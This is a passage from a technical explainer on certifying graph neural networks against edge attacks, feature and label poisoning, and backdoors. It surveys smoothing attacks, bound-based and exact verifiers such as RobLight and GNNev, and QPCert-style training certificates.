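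When the attacker could change up to 5% of the edges, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy stayed the same, so a defender who checked it on nodes with known labels would not have noticed the attack.

EvA reduces the number of nodes that receive a certificate, but it does not invalidate any certificate. A certificate computed on the original graph covers only graphs that differ from it by up to three deletions, and the altered graph is outside that set. The certificates that remain on the altered graph are also valid, since no three deletions from that graph can change those predictions.

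Removing a prediction's certificate is much easier than changing the prediction. With these settings, the two-class proof covers three deletions only if the winning class has at least about 97% of the vote. Lowering its share from 98% to 96% removes that certificate but leaves the prediction unchanged. An attacker could exploit this if, for example, a bank automatically accepts certified predictions and sends the others to its staff.

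Akhondzadeh and colleagues also attacked conformal prediction, which offers a different kind of guarantee. It gives each node a set of possible classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The proof assumes that the test nodes and the labelled nodes used for calibration are interchangeable. False edges violate that assumption, so here the attacker does invalidate the guarantee, though the proof is still correct. The share of sets containing the true class fell quickly as the attack budget grew.

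### Proofs from bounds

A defender can also analyse the model itself, without sampling, and calculate how much its scores could change. The first certificates for changes to a graph's edges worked this way. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) covered a class of models that spread predictions or features along random walks, including APPNP-style networks and label propagation.

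In these models, a node's score is an average over the nodes a random walker visits. An attacker who changes edges chooses where the walker can go next. Finding the most damaging changes means solving a Markov decision process, a well-studied problem in which someone picks an action at each node to maximise a long-run reward. Here, the reward is how strongly each visited node favours a rival class. Bojchevski and Günnemann solved this problem exactly and efficiently for many kinds of budget.

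A global budget makes the problem much harder, because a change at one node leaves the attacker fewer changes to make elsewhere. Bojchevski and colleagues later ran the global version on Cora-ML, using a relaxation, and tested only 50 nodes because of the computing time. For insertions, the calculation took more than 12 hours. Smoothing certified significantly more nodes against deletions, but its certificate applies to the vote, while the other applies to the original model. Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate for GCNs also relies on a local budget.

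For other GNNs, a common technique is to work out the lowest and highest value each node could have after every layer. Suppose an attacker may link any one of the three nodes in the toy graph to an outside node at −1. After one round of averaging, the target's value is at least 0.10 and each neighbour's is at least −0.07. The outside node's value is at least −1. Putting all these lowest values into the second round gives

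(0.10 − 0.07 − 0.07 − 1) / 4 = −0.26

The bound is negative, so the result is inconclusive. But the calculation counted the attacker's single insertion several times. Linking the target to the outside node leaves it at 0.13, and linking either neighbour to the outside node leaves it at 0.27. The target stays in class A in every case, although the bound was too loose to prove it.

### Exact verification

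An exact verifier always gives a definite answer if it has enough time. RobLight, a tool by Lu and colleagues, starts from bounds like these and splits the problem whenever the result is inconclusive. It treats every edge that the attacker could change as unknown. To split the problem, it picks an unknown edge close to the target and recalculates the bounds with and without that edge. It stops searching a branch once the bounds settle the answer or it finds a harmful graph.

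The attacker's budget can tighten the bounds. If an attacker may delete at most two of a node's five edges, at least three must remain, so the lowest possible sum is that of the three smallest neighbour values rather than zero. Even so, Lu and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with each unknown edge.

The other approach is to write the whole network as equations and yes-or-no variables, then give them to a general-purpose solver. Hojny and colleagues did this in 2024 for GNNs that add up their neighbours' features, but they considered only deletions. Their tool also compared the predicted class with only one other class, which gives a weaker guarantee.

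GNNev, the tool in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, also handles aggregation by average or maximum and compares the predicted class with all the others. It starts with the equations for the last layer and a loose range for the values that feed into it. If no solution changes the predicted class, the prediction is robust and GNNev doesn't need the earlier layers' equations. Otherwise, it adds the equations for the previous layer and checks again.

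In tests with three-layer networks and up to two deletions, GNNev took at most 40 seconds per node on Cora and 120 seconds on CiteSeer. Its developers also checked a sample of 1,000 nodes on two larger fraud datasets and found that GNNs using an average were generally easier to fool than those using a sum or a maximum. On a network built from Amazon reviews, changing only the username length, within a range of 1 to 10, altered the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes.

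These tools are limited less by the size of the whole graph than by the number of GNN layers and the number of changeable edges near the target. Lu and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier verifiers at about three layers. Edge insertions are a bigger obstacle because almost any pair of nodes could gain an edge, so GNNev considers only the pairs that the user lists.

RobLight is faster than GNNev, according to GNNev's developers. But unlike tools based on general-purpose solvers, RobLight cannot produce a record of the proof for a separate program to check.

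### Proofs that cover training

These certificates all assume that the model's weights stay fixed, so they don't cover poisoning. A poisoning certificate has to show that a model trained on any permitted version of the data would make the same prediction. This is extremely difficult for an ordinary GNN, because no simple formula links the training data to the final weights.

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, avoid the problem by using a result about very wide networks. As the number of hidden units grows without limit, training with a suitable loss gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier. This classifier compares nodes using the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's entry Qᵢⱼ measures how much a small training step on node j would change the network's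 score for node i. With two classes, the score of a test node t is

Σᵢ yᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ, with the sum over the labelled nodes i

where yᵢ is the label, +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight that training chooses between 0 and a fixed maximum.

Suppose there are two labelled nodes, one from each class, with kernel entries of 0.8 and 0.3 and weights of 1. The score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the model predicts the positive class. If poisoning can shift each kernel entry by up to 0.1 and the weights stay the same, the score is still at least 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. But if retraining also lowers the first weight to 0.4, the score becomes 0.28 − 0.4 = −0.12 and the prediction changes, so a proof of stability has to account for training.

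The certificate, called QPCert, covers both effects:

1. Replace training with the equations that the best weights must satisfy. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so these equations identify its solutions exactly, and the bi-level problem becomes a single one.
2. Express the either-or conditions in these equations with two yes-or-no variables for each labelled node.
3. Calculate the lowest and highest value that poisoning could give each kernel entry.
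4. Ask a solver for the lowest score that the test node could have, if its original score was positive. If that score is still positive, the prediction is certified.

Because of the second step, QPCert's computing time depends mainly on the number of labelled nodes, which suits semi-supervised learning. The third step makes QPCert conservative, because it assumes that every kernel entry can take its worst value at once, which an attacker may not be able to achieve. The certificates were close to the best possible for small changes but looser for large ones.

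QPCert covers changes to node features during training, as well as backdoors in which the attacker also alters the test node's features. It assumes that the edges and labels are correct and that the defender knows which nodes could have been altered. The proof is exact only for infinitely wide networks. If a network's narrowest layer has h units, the difference between its scores and those of the infinite-width version shrinks roughly in proportion to ln h/√h, with a probability that approaches one as h grows. Going from 100 units to 10,000 reduces ln h/√h only from 0.46 to 0.09. Gosch and colleagues ran all their experiments on the infinite-width version. Kipf and Welling's GCN for Cora had 16 hidden units.

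In those experiments, GNNs had a higher certified accuracy than a network without edges, even when the attacker could alter every labelled node. The opposite happens under edge attacks. When the edges are correct, averaging over neighbours dilutes the effect of altered features. Among the GNNs, GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy, which Gosch and colleagues connect to these two models' use of sums.

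False labels are easier to handle. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kernel, which depends on the features and edges but not on the labels, so its entries stay fixed and the proof needs no ranges for them. The result is exact for the support vector machine and applies to sufficiently wide networks, but it covers only flipped labels.

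Sabanayagam and colleagues also offer a collective certificate for a whole set of test nodes. Certifying nodes one at a time lets the attacker flip different labels for each node, but a real attacker has to choose one set of flips for all of them. A collective certificate accounts for this, so it can guarantee that more predictions stay the same. A follow-up, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), extends exact certificates to groups of models trained on separate parts of the data and combined by voting.

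Neither QPCert nor the label certificate covers false edges in the training graph, which are Metattack's main changes. Edges are harder to include because they change the averages at many nodes at once, which alters the kernel itself. Gosch, Chen and colleagues address this problem in their 2026 paper on label and structure poisoning.
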